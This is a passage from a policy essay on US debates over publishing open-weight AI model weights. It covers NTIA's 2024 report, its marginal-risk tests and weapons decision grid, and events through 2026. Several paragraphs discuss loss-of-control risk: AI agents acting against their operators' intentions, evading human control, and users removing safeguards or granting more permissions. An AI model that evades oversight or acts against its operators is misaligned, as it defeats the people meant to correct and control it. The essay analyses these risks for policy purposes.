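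Castro's main historical comparison was with encryption. In the early 1990s the US restricted the export of strong encryption for national security reasons. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy, a free program with encryption too strong to export legally. The government investigated Zimmermann but later dropped the case. Castro says policymakers came to see the restrictions as impractical, because criminals could get the software anyway, and as harmful to Americans who needed it for security. Castro wanted the government to regulate particular high-risk uses of AI, such as self-driving cars, rather than the sharing of models.

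The comparison works well for copying, since weights cross borders as easily as code does, but less well for the danger. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, whereas the models MIRI wanted to withhold would help people attack others. Rules on use also do little to stop someone who intends to break the law. A government has far fewer people to restrain with frontier models, because only a few companies can afford to train one, while a single programmer could write Pretty Good Privacy. But that advantage would shrink with time. If MIRI was right that the computing needed halves every eight months, then four years after a withheld model was trained, someone else could match it with about a sixty-fourth of the computing.

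## How NTIA's July 2024 report answered the call for limits

In its report to the president, NTIA advised against restricting the publication of model weights for the time being. It found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate then or "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It recommended that the government watch for danger and prepare to respond.

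NTIA wrote that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk", whereas MIRI had wanted evidence of safety before a release.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA considered three options: restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitor the models while building the capacity to respond, or accept or promote openness. Restriction could mean a ban on publication, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, or compulsory staged release.

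The report makes a short case for restriction. Limits could make it harder for malicious people to adapt models, such as those trained on biological data, to cause harm. They could also deny help to "countries of concern". In 2024 many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models built elsewhere, so a rival state that downloaded one could avoid some of the effect of US controls on advanced chips.

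The report makes a longer case against restrictions, arguing that they would reduce outside scrutiny of models, slow research on safety and bias, and might drive talent and investment abroad. NTIA thought that narrow restrictions would do less damage than broad ones, but a badly drawn restriction could also miss the harm. The clearest marginal risk it found was AI-generated sexual imagery of children and of people who had not consented. People make these images with models far below 10 billion parameters, which fall outside the executive order's definition of dual-use foundation models, so a limit on dual-use models in 2024 would have missed this harm. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, offered more help than the internet did.

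NTIA added that if other countries able to build such models allowed their release, the risks would persist whatever the US did. This objection was weaker in 2024 than it is now, because if American open-weight models were ahead then, withholding the next one would have kept its capabilities from the rest of the world, at least for a while.

Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections cover the publication of weights. Courts have given source code some protection, and the Abundance Institute, a policy group, argued that weights likewise communicate information to a computer. NTIA cited an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein for the opposite view and did not settle the question. In an endnote, it suggested that a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.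 If that is right, limits were easier to defend legally on the grounds of loss of control than on the grounds of what a model might write.

Promoting openness, for instance through subsidies, would have put the least burden on developers. NTIA rejected it as the overall policy because it would make it harder for the government to understand and prepare for new risks. NTIA instead chose monitoring, with some support for openness, even though monitoring would cost the government a good deal, burden small companies, and might expose trade secrets.

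### What counted as marginal risk

For a risk to count as marginal, NTIA required it to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already public.

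The third condition makes sense because nobody can recall a published model. But it also makes each release easier to justify after the one before, because once one developer has published a dangerous model, an equally dangerous one adds little marginal risk. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another, but it offered no rule to stop the baseline level of risk from rising.

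The second condition fits the report's own findings poorly. Taken literally, it excludes sexual imagery made with small models, because those models fall outside the definition, but NTIA counted the imagery as a marginal risk anyway. That was sensible, though it suggests that the parameter threshold was hindering the analysis.

NTIA also admitted a problem with waiting for evidence. Most research concerns models already released, so it reveals little about future models. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". By then, restricting an open-weight model would be largely useless. NTIA defended waiting by arguing that a ban would also prevent people from gathering the evidence.

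The words "closed or open" suggest a partial solution. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the government can study it there before anyone publishes a model that has it. NTIA based its monitoring plan on this idea.

### Loss of control in an endnote

Evading human control was one of the order's three examples of danger, but NTIA dealt with it mainly in endnote 7. NTIA called the risk "as-yet speculative" and said harm would probably require AI systems with abilities beyond any then known, and with more permissions and resources than people were giving them. Agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as produce text, could not yet do complex or open-ended tasks independently. NTIA quoted a researcher who said they had done well at the game Minecraft but were mostly too unreliable for real use. Because the work was at such an early stage, NTIA said it could not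 "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth". The endnote cites no comment from the docket.

This description of agents was fair in 2024 but is now badly out of date. Agents in 2026 can complete software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer, with little supervision. An agency writing the report today could not justify leaving the subject in an endnote on the grounds that agents are weak.

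Stronger agents do not make loss of control certain. A system would also have to act against its operators' intentions and have access to enough money, computers or other resources to do serious damage. The endnote's point about permissions is therefore still partly valid. But it is less reassuring for open-weight models because, as NTIA itself recognised, users can run them with more permissions than the developer intended, so the developer can't limit their access.

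### The monitoring plan

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on the results. To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits of the most capable closed models and require them where it had the authority. It would also fund research and keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have measurable indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.

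Evaluation would mean comparing the indicators with the thresholds. If a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would consider intervening. It might keep a class of models off the market or allow the public to use them only through a hosted service. It might instead control something other than the models, such as the physical materials for a weapon.

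The plan gave advocates of limits a way to get them eventually, but NTIA set no deadline and left the thresholds for later. It also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

Much depended on the length of what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open-weight ones, and commenters disagreed about it. The Center for AI Policy used benchmark scores to estimate it at about a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI thought open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's. Stability AI argued that the gap was closing, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but Llama 2 had taken about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate, and the research group EleutherAI called the gap hard to predict because open developers'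 funding could disappear at any time.

The lag between closed and open-weight models now looks shorter, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so open models can use it to catch up with a closed model even if the closed model's weights never leak. These estimates measure different things, so they don't give an exact rate of change. But NTIA's report came nine months after the executive order, and a new capability could now reach open-weight models before a similar inquiry finished.

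### How the weapons grid would work

In an appendix, NTIA illustrated the plan with the risk that AI helps more people make a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much specialised education someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The answers lead to one or more of four options:

- 0: do nothing;
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models;
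- 2: restrict specific materials;
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models with certain kinds of data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
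| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose experts test a model and find that it could guide someone with a relevant bachelor's degree through making a particular weapon. Only licensed sellers may sell the materials, and only to licensed buyers. This case falls in the second cell of the bottom row, where the only option is 1. The responsible agency would then consider restricting that class of models, though it would not have to. Presumably NTIA left out option 2 because the materials are already tightly controlled.

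If the experts had decided that the person needed a master's degree, the answer would have been to do nothing. The answer depends too heavily on a distinction that is hard to measure. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not establish whether AI helped novices. The grid also omits marginal risk, since neither question covers whether an open-weight model adds risk beyond that of a closed one.

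NTIA said the template was meant to show how decisions might work, and it did not recommend these particular thresholds. It did not make a similar template for loss of control, where it is much less obvious what the rows and columns would be.

### Which advocates of caution appear

Neither Campaign for AI Safety nor MIRI appears in the body of the report or its 286 endnotes. NTIA cited roughly fifty commenters, generally to support a particular statement, and didn't mention most of the docket, so the omission doesn't show that its staff ignored either group.

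NTIA did cite several cautious commenters, though often on side issues. It cited the Center for AI Policy for its estimate of the runway but not for its proposal to keep high-risk weights private. It cited the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, only for the point that openness is a spectrum. It cited the Transformative Futures Institute on the advantages of structured access.

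Two other comments came closer to the main question. NTIA used one from Anthony Barrett, who commented as an individual, on how easily users can remove safeguards and why developers should try a staged release before publishing weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, a biological design tool. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre wanted the government to prepare export controls on models in case they became necessary, which is close to what NTIA recommended for restrictions in general.

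### Policy after the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Under the order, the government was to collect safety-test results from developers of certain powerful models, which NTIA had counted as progress towards a better evidence base. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan supported open-weight models, a position nearer to the third option than to the monitoring NTIA had chosen.

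The dispute returned in July 2026 with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* says K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered procurement restrictions and security warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence.

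Officials now worried about Americans using Chinese weights, whereas in 2024 NTIA had worried about foreign rivals using American ones. The measures under discussion would not have stopped anyone from publishing a model or a criminal from downloading it, so they would have done little about the misuse and loss of control that concerned MIRI.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but later signed. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, which sells access to closed models.

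Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

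Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Amodei did not claim to know this would happen, and thought testing should settle such questions.

NTIA had admitted that proof of danger might come too late, and testing before release would address that problem. But Amodei did not explain what should happen to an open-weight model that failed. If the developer could not publish it, the policy would be a conditional limit on weights; otherwise, the test would mainly serve as a warning to the public. Amodei also acknowledged that effective testing would have to be global and include China.

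By then, the administration had become more involved with closed models. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest ones, although a White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. In August, Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, described a new testing framework. Developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would submit them to the government before release. The process was voluntary, though executives thought it risky to skip, and American open-weight models were exempt.

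NTIA's plan partly justifies testing closed models first, because their abilities give warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. But NTIA wanted the government to be ready to restrict open weights if the warning was serious, and the framework as reported doesn't include that step. The exemption also means that open-weight releases get less scrutiny, even though they are harder to reverse.

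Export controls remain a possibility, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at the right chokepoints. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower American response of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation, and efforts to build competitive open-weight models at home.
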